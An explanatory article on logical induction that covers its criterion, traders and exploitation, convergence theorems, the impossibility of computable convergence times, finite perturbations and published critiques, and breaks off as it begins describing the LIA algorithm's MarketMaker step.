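# Finite-time guarantees and convergence rates in logical induction

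## What a logical inductor is and what its theorems promise

Logical induction is a theory of how a computable reasoner can assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines a standard for such reasoners, the logical induction criterion, gives an algorithm that meets it, and proves that any reasoner meeting it has many good properties. These properties are only guaranteed to hold eventually. A reasoner can satisfy every one of the theorems and still be badly wrong for a very long time first, so the speed of logical induction is a separate question.

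Logical induction addresses a gap in ordinary probability theory, which does not allow uncertainty about claims that logic alone settles. Someone who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of π might sensibly put the chance that it is a 7 at 10 per cent, but the probability axioms forbid this. If the digit is a 7, then "1+1=2" logically implies that it is, and a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A reasoner who obeys the axioms must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2.

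The classical argument for the probability axioms is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets (a "Dutch book") that loses money for certain. This standard is too strict for mathematical statements, because a bookmaker needs to know only one theorem that the reasoner doesn't. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) explains the logical induction criterion as a weaker demand that no bookmaker with limited computing power can win arbitrarily large sums unless it also risks arbitrarily large sums. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, still states the criterion this way and suggests it for a program that must estimate what another program will do before a proof is available.

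### Prices, proofs and plausible worlds

Logical induction treats each sentence $\phi$ of a formal language as a share that is worth one dollar if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false. On day $n$ the reasoner writes down a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$ between 0 and 1 for every sentence, which is its probability for $\phi$. The computable sequence of price lists $\mathbb{P}_1, \mathbb{P}_2, \ldots$ is the *market*. Garrabrant and colleagues picture it as a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. The reasoner has to write everything down so that what it already believes is separate from what it could work out. For example, most people know that 1+1 is even, but they have to count to tell whether a sum of fourteen ones is even.

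A *deductive process* runs alongside the market. It is a computable procedure that releases a growing finite set of proved sentences, $D_1 \subseteq D_2 \subseteq D_3 \subseteq \ldots$ In the standard example, $D_n$ contains all the theorems of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that have a proof of at most $n$ characters. A "day" is a step in this sequence and has no fixed length in hours.

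A *plausible world* on day $n$ is an assignment of true and false to all sentences that respects Boolean logic and makes everything in $D_n$ true. Such a world can be mathematically impossible. For example, until the deductive process has released "1+1=2", or sentences that yield it by Boolean logic, there is a plausible world in which 1+1=2 is false. Plausible worlds represent the possibilities that the proofs so far leave open, and the set of them shrinks as more proofs arrive.

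### Traders

A *trader* is a strategy that issues a set of buy and sell orders for each day. Suppose $\phi$ costs 40 cents, $\psi$ costs 30 cents, and the trader buys three shares of $\phi$ and sells two of $\psi$. It pays 1.20 dollars and receives 60 cents, so its position is

$$-0.6 + 3\phi - 2\psi.$$

The position is worth 2.40 dollars in a world where $\phi$ is true and $\psi$ is false, and minus 2.60 dollars in a world where $\phi$ is false and $\psi$ is true. Like every trade, it is worth zero at the market's own prices, so a trader gains only where those prices turn out to be wrong.

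The trader must produce its orders for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$, so its computation time can grow from day to day, but not exponentially. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time for convenience; a tighter limit on the traders would give a weaker reasoner that needs less computation.

The orders must also vary continuously with the prices, because the reasoner sets its prices based on what traders will do, and what traders do depends on the prices. Suppose a sentence $\chi$ is true exactly when its own price is under 50 cents. A trader that buys $\chi$ below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or above will trade at every price and be right each time. If the order has to change smoothly from buying to selling, the trader does nothing at some price in between, and the reasoner can choose that price. In a comment on Yuan's post, Oscar Cunningham gives an everyday version, in which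 a strategy has to slide from "for" to "against" over a small interval around 60 per cent instead of switching at 60 per cent. When orders are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are prices at which a given trader makes no bet.

Continuity slightly weakens the numerical bounds one can prove. A trader that wants to buy a share when the price is below 90 cents has to increase its purchase gradually, for example from nothing at 90 cents to a full share at 85. At a price just below 90 cents, it therefore earns only part of the profit it would make by buying the whole share.

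### Exploitation and the criterion

Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share of it every day. Let $t$ be the day on which the deductive process releases "1+1=2". Before day $t$, the shares are all worthless in some plausible world, and in that world the trader has lost 50 cents a day, for a total of less than $t/2$ dollars. From day $t$ onward, every share is worth a dollar in every plausible world, so the trader is ahead by 50 cents for each share it has ever bought. Its gain grows without limit, although it only ever risked a finite sum.

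Garrabrant and colleagues generalise this into a definition. Let $T_i$ be the trader's position from day $i$ and $\mathbb{W}$ a plausible world. The trader *exploits* the market if the set of values

$$\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big), \quad \text{over all days } n \text{ and all worlds } \mathbb{W} \text{ plausible on day } n,$$

has a lower bound and no upper bound. In words, the trader's net worth never falls below some fixed floor, on any day and in any world plausible that day, while it rises above every ceiling in some of them.

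A trader can exploit the market even if its shares never pay out. Suppose arithmetic proves "$\phi$ or $\psi$" but settles neither one, and a trader buys ten shares of $\phi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents, spending 5 dollars in total. Once the deductive process releases "$\phi$ or $\psi$", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least 10 dollars. A trader that could repeat this forever would exploit the market without holding shares of any provable sentence.

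A market is a *logical inductor* if it meets the *logical induction criterion*, which requires that no polynomial-time trader exploits it. The 2016 paper's main result is that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process, and the paper's algorithm, LIA, constructs one.

The criterion distinguishes only between finite and infinite profit. A trader that earns a million dollars from the market and then stops has not exploited it. Each trader with bounded losses must also have bounded gains, but the criterion gives no value for the bound, which may differ between traders, so results derived from the criterion give no explicit bounds either.

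### Three theorems

Convergence concerns a single sentence. For every $\phi$ the limit

$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi) = \lim_{n \to \infty} \mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$$

exists. It is 1 if $\phi$ is a theorem, 0 if $\phi$ is refutable, and strictly between the two if the axioms leave $\phi$ open. The proof turns a failure to converge into a source of income. If the price dipped below $p - \varepsilon$ and rose above $p + \varepsilon$ infinitely often, a trader could buy one share at each dip and sell it at the next peak. It would gain at least $2\varepsilon$ per swing and never hold more than one share, so its losses would stay limited while its gains did not. (The rigorous version uses gradual orders and earns somewhat less.) The swings must therefore stop. How many there are before they stop the proof leaves open.

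Convergence alone is not impressive. A reasoner that priced everything at zero and raised each sentence to one when its proof arrived would get every theorem right in the limit, and would never have predicted anything. Provability induction is the result that rules this reasoner out. Let $\phi_1, \phi_2, \ldots$ be a sequence of theorems that a polynomial-time program can write down, however hard they are to prove. Then

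$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) \to 1 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$

Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Let $\phi_n$ be the sentence "on input $n$ the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Each $\phi_n$ is short and can be proved by running the program to the end, but the run may last until a much later day $f(n)$. A logical inductor eventually gives $\phi_n$ a high price by day $n$, $f(n) - n$ days before the run finishes. The proof again uses a patient trader, which buys a share of $\phi_n$ when the price is under $1 - \varepsilon$, waits until $\phi_n is proved, gains at least $\varepsilon$, and starts again. If such low prices recurred forever, the trader would exploit the market.

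Many sequences mix true and false sentences in a pattern that no fast program can predict, and for these one can only ask that the prices be right on average. Write $\mathrm{Thm}(\phi_i)$ for 1 if $\phi_i$ is a theorem and 0 if it is not, and let each sentence in the sequence be one that the axioms decide. Choose weights $w_i$ between 0 and 1 with an infinite sum, which pick out the days of interest and may depend continuously on the prices. (The rule for the weights must itself run in polynomial time.) The theorem on recurring unbiasedness is that the weighted average error

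$$\frac{\sum_{i \le n} w_i\,\big(\mathbb{P}_i(\phi_i) - \mathrm{Thm}(\phi_i)\big)}{\sum_{i \le n} w_i}$$

has 0 as a limit point. If the average converges at all, it converges to 0. Otherwise it only comes back arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, and in between it may wander.

An example in the same paper shows how far the average error can stray from zero. Sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and those in each cluster are all true or all false, depending on the parity of a digit of π too remote to compute in practice. The sensible price is 50 cents throughout. Each new cluster makes up at least nine tenths of all the sentences so far, so the average error (with all weights equal to 1) must lie between −0.5 and −0.4 at the end of a true cluster, and between 0.4 and 0.5 at the end of a false one. It crosses zero only when moving between these two ranges, and each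 crossing comes roughly ten times later than the last, or later still. The theorem holds here even though the average looks very bad on nearly every day.

### What "timely" means

Garrabrant and colleagues describe results like provability induction by saying that the inductor learns a pattern "in a timely manner", and the phrase invites misreading. By their definition, a market assigns probabilities $p_n$ to sentences $\phi_n$ in a timely manner if for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a day $N$ such that, for all $n > N$,

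$$|\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) - p_n| < \varepsilon.$$

They add that "there are no requirements on how large $N$ gets as a function of $\varepsilon$". A market that priced every $\phi_n$ at zero until day $10^{100}$, and at one dollar from then on, would fit the definition with $p_n = 1$. "Timely" means that, beyond day $N$, the price of $\phi_n$ is right by day $n$, even if the proof appears on day $2^n$. It doesn't mean that $N$ is small, so Yuan is right to include "eventually" when he writes that the inductor "eventually outpaces" the deductive process.

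"The $n$th sentence by the $n$th day" does not give the inductor's learning speed. If a fast program can list $\phi_1, \phi_2, \phi_3, \ldots$, another can list every second member, or the members numbered $n^2$ or $10n^3 + 3$. Provability induction covers these sequences of theorems too, so the inductor will in time be learning the original sequence at two sentences a day, or at any polynomial pace. But each thinned-out sequence has its own $N$, and the theorem puts no limit on any of them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), an abridged version of the logical induction paper, lists this among the drawbacks of its algorithm, whose properties hold "asymptotically (with poor convergence bounds) or in the limit".

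### Four quantities that a rate could bound

How fast a logical inductor learns could mean at least four different numbers, which a toy example separates. Let $\phi_1, \phi_2, \ldots$ be theorems, and suppose the proof of $\phi_n$ arrives on day $n+1$. On day $n$ the market prices $\phi_n$ at one dollar, except on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, when the price is 50 cents. An error counts as a mistake if it exceeds 0.1.

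The *convergence time* is the day after which no mistake happens, here day 100,000. This is the $N$ in the definition of "timely", and Garrabrant and colleagues show that no computable function can give it for every theorem. The *mistake count* is the total number of mistakes, here six. The *total profit* of a trader that buys one share a day is 3 dollars, since it gains 50 cents on each of the six days with a mistake and nothing on the others. The *average error* is the sum of the errors divided by the number of days.

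The table gives all four for this market and three others. In the second market, the six bad days come at the start. In the third, the price is slightly low every day. In the fourth, the 50-cent days recur forever, at every power of ten.

| | 50 cents on days 1, 10, …, 100,000 | 50 cents on days 1 to 6 | 95 cents every day | 50 cents at every power of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence time | day 100,000 | day 6 | no mistakes at all | none |
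| Mistake count | 6 | 6 | 0 | infinite |
| Total profit | 3 dollars | 3 dollars | unlimited | unlimited |
| Average error after a million days | 0.000003 | 0.000003 | 0.05 | 0.0000035 |

A bound on one of these measures need not bound another. The first two markets have the same mistake count and the same profit, but one takes over sixteen thousand times as long to settle, and its last bad day could be moved to day $10^{100}$ without changing either number. The 95-cent market makes no mistakes at the chosen threshold, yet the daily buyer still profits from it for ever, because traders can exploit errors below the threshold. In the fourth market the average error tends to zero although the mistakes never end. No logical inductor could behave like either of these last two markets for ever, because the daily buyer would exploit it. But a guarantee about the mistake count alone would not rule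 out the 95-cent market, and one about average error alone would not rule out the fourth. Some bounds do imply others in one direction. For example, with one sentence a day, a convergence time of $N$ caps the mistake count at $N$.

Two other measures are closely related to average error. The first, the average in recurring unbiasedness, keeps the sign of each error, so overpricing cancels underpricing. A market that prices every sentence at 50 cents in an alternating list of theorems and falsehoods therefore has an average close to zero, even though it is wrong by 50 cents every time. The second, *regret*, is the usual measure in the study of online learning (prediction one item at a time). It is the forecaster's total loss minus the total loss of the best rule in some comparison class. In the toy case, the rule "price everything at one dollar" has no loss, so if loss is the size of the error,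 regret is the total error. For the alternating list, regret depends on the comparison class. Against rules that always use one fixed price, the 50-cent market has no regret over any even number of days, because every fixed price does equally badly. If the class also includes the rule that alternates between one dollar and zero, the market's regret grows by 50 cents a day.

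## Two limits on what can be promised

Two results limit the guarantees we can give about how quickly a logical inductor converges. The logical induction criterion doesn't constrain an inductor's behavior over any finite stretch of days, so it implies no bound that holds by a specific day. Even if we fix a particular inductor, no computable function gives a convergence time for every theorem. Both results come from the 2016 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues, and neither depends on the details of their algorithm.

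### Changing the prices on finitely many days

Let $\mathbb{P}$ and $\mathbb{P}'$ be two markets with $\mathbb{P}_n = \mathbb{P}'_n$ for all but finitely many days $n$. Then $\mathbb{P}$ is a logical inductor if and only if $\mathbb{P}'$ is. Garrabrant and colleagues call this closure under finite perturbations. In their example, a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after every price on day 23 is set to zero.

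The proof converts a trader that exploits one market into a trader that exploits the other. Suppose $T$ exploits the altered market $\mathbb{P}'$, and let $N$ be a day from which the two markets agree. Running $T$ unchanged against $\mathbb{P}$ may not work, because $T$'s trades can depend on old prices. For example, $T$ might buy a number of shares of $\phi$ each day equal to the price of $\phi$ on day 1. If that price was one dollar in $\mathbb{P}'$ and zero in $\mathbb{P}$, then $T$ buys one share a day in $\mathbb{P}'$ and none in $\mathbb{P}$.

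The remedy is to write the early prices of $\mathbb{P}'$ into the trader's program as constants. Wherever $T$ would look up a price from before day $N$, the new trader $T'$ uses the stored constant. It then places the same orders against $\mathbb{P}$ as $T$ places against $\mathbb{P}'$.

The two traders still pay different prices before day $N$. Let $s$ be the total number of shares that $T$ buys and sells in that period. All prices lie between zero and one dollar, so the alteration changes the cost of each share by at most a dollar. From day $N$ onward, orders and prices both agree. Therefore, on every day $n$ and in every world $\mathbb{W}$,

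$$\left|\,\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n} T_i(\mathbb{P}')\Big) - \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n} T'_i(\mathbb{P})\Big)\right| \le s.$$

Because $s$ is fixed, a net worth that is bounded below but not above stays that way after a shift of at most $s$ dollars. So if the net worth of $T$ is bounded below but not above, $T'$ exploits $\mathbb{P}$. No trader can exploit a logical inductor, so if $\mathbb{P}$ is one, no trader exploits $\mathbb{P}'$ either.

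The new trader also runs in polynomial time, as required, because a finite table of constants doesn't affect how its running time grows, even if the table has $10^{100}$ entries, too many for anyone to write down.

The table must be finite. It is finite if the alteration changes only finitely many prices, or if each day's list gives a non-zero price to only finitely many sentences, as LIA's lists do. The general definition of a market also allows infinite lists, and the theorem can fail for those. Let $\chi_n$ be the sentence "LIA's price for $\chi_n$ on day $n$ is below 50 cents". LIA is computable, so arithmetic settles every $\chi_n$, and LIA's price for it on day $n$ is always wrong by at least 50 cents. Now replace LIA's list for day 1 with an infinite list that prices every true $\chi_n$ at one dollar and every false one at zero. A trader can use that list to decide which way to bet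 on each $\chi_n$, waiting for the deductive process to settle each bet before placing the next. It gains at least 50 cents per bet forever, so altering one day makes the market exploitable. Everything below concerns alterations with finite lists, for which the proof is sound.

### A market that prices "1+1=3" at one dollar

Suppose we change only LIA's price for "1+1=3", setting it to one dollar on each of the first $10^{100}$ days, and the deductive process refutes the sentence on day 50. The share is then worthless in every plausible world, but the market keeps pricing it at a dollar. A trader that sells one share a day is $10^{100}$ dollars ahead by the time LIA's own prices return. After that, it can gain only from LIA's remaining errors on this sentence, which add up to a finite sum because otherwise the same trader would exploit LIA. The trader's total profit is therefore finite, so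 the market meets the logical induction criterion.

All the theorems about logical inductors apply to this market. For instance, the price of "1+1=3" converges to zero, but it only starts to do so after day $10^{100}$.

The bad days can come late. A market can have sensible prices for $10^{50}$ days and absurd ones for the next $10^{100}$, so a good record doesn't limit later errors. Any finite sequence of finite price lists can begin a logical inductor, since one can write out the sequence and continue with LIA's prices from the following day. A finite record of prices therefore can't show whether a market meets the criterion.

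The order of the quantifiers explains why this does not contradict the convergence theorem. For a theorem $\phi$, convergence means

$$\forall\, \mathbb{P}\;\; \forall\, \varepsilon > 0\;\; \exists\, N\;\; \forall\, n > N:\quad \mathbb{P}_n(\phi) > 1 - \varepsilon,$$

where $\mathbb{P}$ ranges over logical inductors. The day $N$ comes after $\mathbb{P}$ in this formula, so it may be different for each inductor. A bound with a fixed day would need

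$$\forall\, \varepsilon > 0\;\; \exists\, N\;\; \forall\, \mathbb{P}\;\; \forall\, n > N:\quad \mathbb{P}_n(\phi) > 1 - \varepsilon,$$

with one $N$ that serves every logical inductor. This is false. Whatever $N$ someone proposes, one can take a logical inductor and set its price for $\phi$ to zero on day $N+1$.

The same trick rules out numerical bounds on the other measures of speed. If a market prices a released theorem at zero on each of $M$ days, it makes $M$ mistakes, and a trader that buys one share a day gains $M$ dollars. If those are the first $M$ days, the average error on day $M$ is as large as it can be. A numerical bound must therefore be for a particular inductor, such as LIA, whose construction fixes the constants. Claims with an unspecified constant can remain true for altered markets. For example, "the errors on $\phi$ add up to less than some number $C$" still holds after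 an alteration with a larger $C$, but it doesn't give a day by which the errors become small.

Garrabrant and colleagues use this freedom to show that a logical inductor's probabilities conditional on extra axioms form a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms. Conditioning requires dividing by the probability of the extra axioms, which could be zero or nearly zero on some days. If the axioms are consistent, this happens on only finitely many days, so they overwrite those probabilities in the proof.

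A logical inductor's prices have to obey Cromwell's rule only in the limit. The rule, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, is never to give probability 0 or 1 to anything that logic has not settled. On any given day, a logical inductor may be completely certain of an unproved claim. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of certainty that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the other four.

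### No computable convergence time

Choosing a particular inductor avoids the problem of altered days. But Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any logical inductor, no algorithm can take every theorem and tolerance and return an upper bound on the convergence time.

Let $\mathbb{P}$ be a logical inductor over a set of axioms $\Gamma$ that can represent computable functions, meaning that $\Gamma$ is strong enough to prove what any such function outputs on a given input. Peano arithmetic is an example. Let $f$ be a function that takes a sentence $\phi$ and a positive fraction $\varepsilon$ and returns a day, such that

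$$\text{if } \Gamma \text{ proves } \phi, \text{ then } \mathbb{P}_n(\phi) > 1 - \varepsilon \text{ for all } n > f(\phi, \varepsilon).$$

Then $f$ is not computable, even though it is allowed to overestimate the convergence time by any amount and to return any day on sentences that are not theorems.

The proof relies on a property that Garrabrant and colleagues call non-dogmatism, which implies that the limiting price of an unprovable sentence is below 1. Suppose the axioms do not refute a sentence $\psi$, but its price tends to zero. A trader with one dollar buys a share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It never spends more than a dollar, but it buys infinitely many shares. The deductive process never refutes $\psi$, so on every day there is a plausible world in which each share is worth a dollar. The trader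 would therefore exploit the market, which is impossible if the market is a logical inductor, so the limiting price of $\psi$ must be above zero. Now let $\psi$ be the negation of an unprovable sentence $\phi$. The limiting prices of $\phi$ and its negation add up to 1, so the limiting price of $\phi$ is below 1.

Suppose now that someone had a computable $f$. Given any sentence $\phi$, a computer could run two searches in parallel. One search goes through all possible proofs from $\Gamma$, and if it finds a proof of $\phi$ the computer answers "theorem". The other goes through all pairs of positive whole numbers $b$ and $n$, looking for a pair with

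$$n > f\!\left(\phi, \tfrac{1}{b}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{P}_n(\phi) \le 1 - \tfrac{1}{b}.$$

If it finds one, the computer answers "not a theorem".

If $\phi$ is a theorem, the proof search eventually succeeds. The price search cannot succeed, because $f$ guarantees that the price stays above $1 - 1/b$ after day $f(\phi, 1/b)$. If $\phi$ is not a theorem, the proof search never succeeds. The limiting price of $\phi$ is then below 1, so it is below $1 - 1/b$ for some large enough $b$. All sufficiently late days then satisfy both conditions, and the price search succeeds. In either case the computer stops with the right answer.

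The computer would therefore decide, for every sentence, whether $\Gamma$ proves it, which no algorithm can do for axioms this strong. If $\Gamma$ proves only true statements about whole numbers, this would also solve the halting problem, since $\phi$ could be the sentence "program $M$ halts".

The price search has to try every $b$ because an unprovable sentence can have a limiting price very close to 1. If the limit is 0.995, the price may never fall to 0.99, so the search might never succeed with $b = 100$, but it will eventually succeed with any $b$ above 200.

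It follows that no computable function $g(\phi, \varepsilon)$ can bound the convergence times of LIA. Even if $g$ is a tower of tens as high as the number of symbols in $\phi$, divided by $\varepsilon$ and rounded up, there is some theorem $\phi$ and some tolerance $\varepsilon$ for which LIA's price is still too low on a day after $g(\phi, \varepsilon)$.

Asking for only rough accuracy doesn't help. Suppose a computable function $g$ returned, for each theorem, a day after which its price stays above two thirds. For any sentence $\phi$, a program could search in parallel for a day after $g(\phi)$ when the price of $\phi$ is at most two thirds and a day after $g(\neg\phi)$ when the price of $\neg\phi$ is at most two thirds. At least one such day must exist, because the limiting prices of $\phi$ and $\neg\phi$ add up to 1, so at least one of them is at most a half. If the program first finds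 such a day for $\phi$, then $\phi$ is not a theorem, and the program labels $\phi$ "no". If it first finds one for $\neg\phi$, then $\phi$ is not refutable, and the program labels $\phi$ "yes". The program would therefore label every theorem "yes" and every refutable sentence "no".

No program can sort sentences in this way. A counterexample is the sentence "this program puts this very sentence on the 'no' list". If the program puts it on the "no" list, the axioms prove it, so it belongs on the "yes" list. If the program puts it on the "yes" list, the axioms refute it, so it belongs on the "no" list.

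### What the proposition leaves open

The impossibility result rules out a single program that computes convergence times for all theorems. For one theorem and one tolerance, the convergence time is a number, and some program prints that number, even if nobody knows which program it is. The proof also does not apply to a class of sentences that a known procedure can decide, such as statements of the form "1+1+…+1 is even". A computable convergence time for this class would decide which of its members are theorems, but this is no contradiction, because counting the ones already decides that. Computable bounds for restricted classes are therefore possible in principle, and whether they hold depends on the inductor.

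A bound can also depend on the day a sentence is proved. If the deductive process runs in polynomial time, any logical inductor can be modified to price each sentence at one dollar forever once the process has released it, and the result is still a logical inductor. A trader that exploited the new market could drop its trades in released sentences, because buying or selling them for a dollar gains nothing in any plausible world. It could also work out which old prices the new rule had changed. It would then exploit the original market, which is impossible because that market is a logical inductor. In the new market, each theorem has the right price from the day of its proof onward.

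This doesn't contradict the proposition, because no computable function of a sentence bounds how long its proof takes to arrive. But the bound has little value by itself, since a reasoner that makes no predictions and only records proofs as they arrive also satisfies it.

Mistake counts are a third possibility, because the proposition only concerns the date of the last mistake. A simple sequence from computability theory shows that a count can be easy to bound even when no computable function gives the date. Number all computer programs 1, 2, 3, … and let

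$$q_n = \sum \big\{\, 2^{-i} : i \le n \text{ and program } i \text{ halts within } n \text{ steps} \,\big\}.$$

A computer can calculate each $q_n$ by running the first $n$ programs for $n$ steps. The sequence never decreases and never exceeds 1, so it converges. But no computable function gives its convergence time. For any program $i$, such a function would give a day $r$ after which the sequence rises by at most $2^{-(i+1)}$. Program $i$ could not halt after both day $r$ and day $i$, because that would add $2^{-i}$, which is twice as much. Running the program until the later of those two days would then settle whether it ever halts. The logician Ernst Specker published the first sequences of this kind in 1949.

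The number of large movements, however, is easy to bound. A nondecreasing sequence between 0 and 1 can make at most $1/\varepsilon$ separate rises of size $\varepsilon$. Someone watching $q_n$ therefore knows that it will make at most ten separate rises of 0.1, but cannot tell whether the latest was the last. This argument does not apply directly to a logical inductor's prices, because they can fall as well as rise. Bounding the number of their swings requires a bound on the profit of a trader that buys low and sells high, and such bounds exist for LIA.

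### The limiting prices are not a logical inductor

A market that used the limiting prices $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ every day would fail the logical induction criterion, even though those prices are correct on every sentence the axioms prove or disprove and obey the laws of probability on the rest. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, a post from the online discussion of the theory, proves this for any market whose prices never change.

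The argument assumes that the language contains symbols $b_1, b_2, b_3, \ldots$ that the axioms never mention, so each can be true or false like the result of a coin toss. For each $m$ there are $2^m$ sentences that describe a complete outcome for the first $m$ tosses, and exactly one is true in any plausible world. Their prices must add up to 1, since otherwise a trader could buy or sell the whole set every day for a sure gain. So at least one of them costs no more than $2^{-m}$ dollars.

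A trader now goes through all these sentences, one a day. Each morning it sells whatever it bought the day before, and then it buys one dollar's worth of the next sentence. The prices never change, so it always gets its dollar back, and its net worth never falls below minus one dollar. When it reaches the cheapest sentence about ten tosses, which costs at most 1/1,024 of a dollar, it gets at least 1,024 shares. In a world where that sentence is true, the trader is at least 1,023 dollars ahead until the next morning. With twenty tosses the figure is over a million. Its net worth has a floor and no ceiling, so it exploits the market. (If a sentence costs nothing at all, the trader simply takes a very large number of shares.)

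The post also builds such a family of sentences in ordinary arithmetic from claims that various theories are consistent. A commenter points out that some combinations of truth values for these claims are contradictory. For example, if Peano arithmetic plus the claim of its own consistency is consistent, then so is Peano arithmetic alone, so no world can make the first claim true and the second false. The commenter repairs the example with self-referential sentences.

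If the price lists stopped changing on some day $N$, the trader could start trading on day $N$ and make the same gains. A logical inductor therefore never reaches a day after which every price is final, and no single convergence time holds for all sentences at zero tolerance.

Together with closure under finite perturbations, this shows that the criterion applies to whole sequences of prices. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* describes it as "a restriction on the dance of the traders as they approach the limit". A market with absurd prices for $10^{100}$ days can meet the criterion, while a market with perfectly coherent prices every day fails. We therefore cannot tell whether a market meets the criterion from how close a day's prices are to $\mathbb{P}_\infty$.

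The post interprets the result as a sign that the criterion is too strong and suggests two ways to weaken the definition of exploitation. One is to count a trader's gains only if they are unbounded in a set of worlds with positive probability. The trader above makes its unlimited gains in a world where every further coin toss has the less likely outcome, which has probability zero. No finite description can single out that world either. If a program could list its outcomes, a logical inductor's limiting price for the first n of them all occurring would stay above some fixed positive number for every n. It seems reasonable not to require protection against bets on such a world.

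The other suggestion is to require that the trader's net worth tends to infinity in some world, instead of only reaching ever higher peaks. In the world where the trader above does best, it is down a dollar on most days and has a very high net worth on a few.

The commenter doubts that this second change would let constant markets pass. A different trader could buy ever longer conjunctions, $\phi_1$, then $\phi_1 \wedge \phi_2$, then $\phi_1 \wedge \phi_2 \wedge \phi_3$, and so on. It spends $2^{-n}$ dollars on the $n$th conjunction, choosing the sentences so that this conjunction costs at most $2^{-n}$. It gets at least one share each time and spends at most a dollar in total, so if all the sentences are true, its net worth tends to infinity. When a conjunction is too expensive, the trader sells back the conjunctions it affects at the price it paid and tries another sentence. The comment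 only sketches this argument and doesn't show how to make the orders continuous. If it is right, requiring steady growth would still exclude every constant market, and only the change based on the probability of worlds would remain as a way to admit $\mathbb{P}_\infty$.

### Are asymptotic guarantees worth having?

Some critics hold that a guarantee about the infinite future is useless for judging any actual reasoner, since every actual reasoner stops after finitely many steps. The most detailed statements of this view are in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote the logical induction paper at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The reviews are not about logical induction, but two of the papers they cover are direct forerunners of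 it.

One of these papers, *Inductive Coherence*, defines a weaker standard for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences, which every logical inductor meets. A decision maker who has to act soon must use the probability from an early step, and an external reviewer strongly suspected that no algorithm could determine whether that probability is close to its limit.

The suspicion was correct, and a short argument proves it for logical inductors too. Suppose an algorithm could decide whether a sentence's price on a given day is within one quarter of its limit. A program could use it to find such a day and then check whether the price is above one half. The program would answer yes for every theorem and no for every refutable sentence, but the self-referential sentence described earlier shows that no program can do this.

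An internal reviewer at Open Philanthropy made two further objections to the same paper. The standard allows a system to be certain of something it has not proved, as long as more computation would eventually correct it, so the system might be dangerous with limited computation. The reviewer also doubted that the results help explain a system that thinks for a finite time and then acts. Because the logical induction criterion is closed under finite perturbations, a market can satisfy it while pricing "1+1=3" at a dollar for $10^{100}$ days, so both objections apply to the criterion too.

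This reviewer preferred to study whether a fixed system behaves reasonably, and gave an example from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. Q-learning, a popular method, tends to overestimate how good a situation is. Researchers found this bias, designed double Q-learning to remove it, and then got better performance from modern systems. Such results describe errors that a system makes now. The reviewer allowed that asymptotic properties could become the critical issue if computing power were nearly unlimited.

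The other forerunner is about predicting outcomes that arrive after ever longer delays. One external reviewer for Open Philanthropy called its goal of eventually matching the best forecaster very weak and remarked that "asymptotics is 'easy'". The reviewer also found it almost self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power when the question arises only because computing power is limited. A second reviewer judged the algorithm's convergence bounds too weak for practical use and noted that the paper acknowledges this.

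Garrabrant and colleagues concede much of this, calling their logical induction algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and its running time abysmal. They defend it by comparing it to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction. Solomonoff's ideal predictor considers every computable hypothesis about its data, gives more weight to simpler ones, and updates the weights as data arrive. No computer can run it, but its basic recipe of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is now common in statistics and machine learning, where methods that combine several models often work well. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that logical induction will provide a similar recipe for uncertainty about mathematics.

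Garrabrant and colleagues also see the theory as a useful reference point for practical systems that reason about programs or about their own beliefs. These systems will have to rely on approximations, and designers may find it easier to make them reliable if they can relate the approximations to an ideal algorithm with known good properties. For a practical test, they suggest choosing a narrow subject and a set of very fast traders, then using standard numerical methods to find prices at which those traders make almost no bets. They leave open whether such a program would learn logical patterns well.

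The comparison with Solomonoff is weaker on speed. His predictor cannot be run, but its total error has a finite bound that depends on the complexity of the true hypothesis. The logical induction criterion gives no such bound, so the critics are right about the criterion on this point. Their objection has less force against a specific algorithm such as LIA, which places an explicit limit on how much money its traders can make, and this limit holds from the first day.

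## Reading a profit bound off the published algorithm

The limit on traders' profits in LIA follows from lemmas that Garrabrant and colleagues prove about the algorithm's three parts, MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm. Each day, TradingFirm combines a growing collection of traders into a single trader, using Budgeter to limit each one's losses. MarketMaker then finds prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) presents LIA as a mutual recursion, since each day's orders depend on earlier prices and each day's prices depend on the orders.

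### MarketMaker

MarketMaker receives the combined trader's order for the day as a function of the prices. To show that suitable prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues use a rule for adjusting them. Given a price list $\mathbb{V}$, let $T_\phi(\mathbb{V})$ be the number of shares of $\phi$ that the trader would buy at those prices, with a negative number for a sale. The rule replaces the price of each traded sentence $\phi$ by

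$$\max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ \mathbb{V}(\phi) + T_\phi(\mathbb{V}))\big).$$

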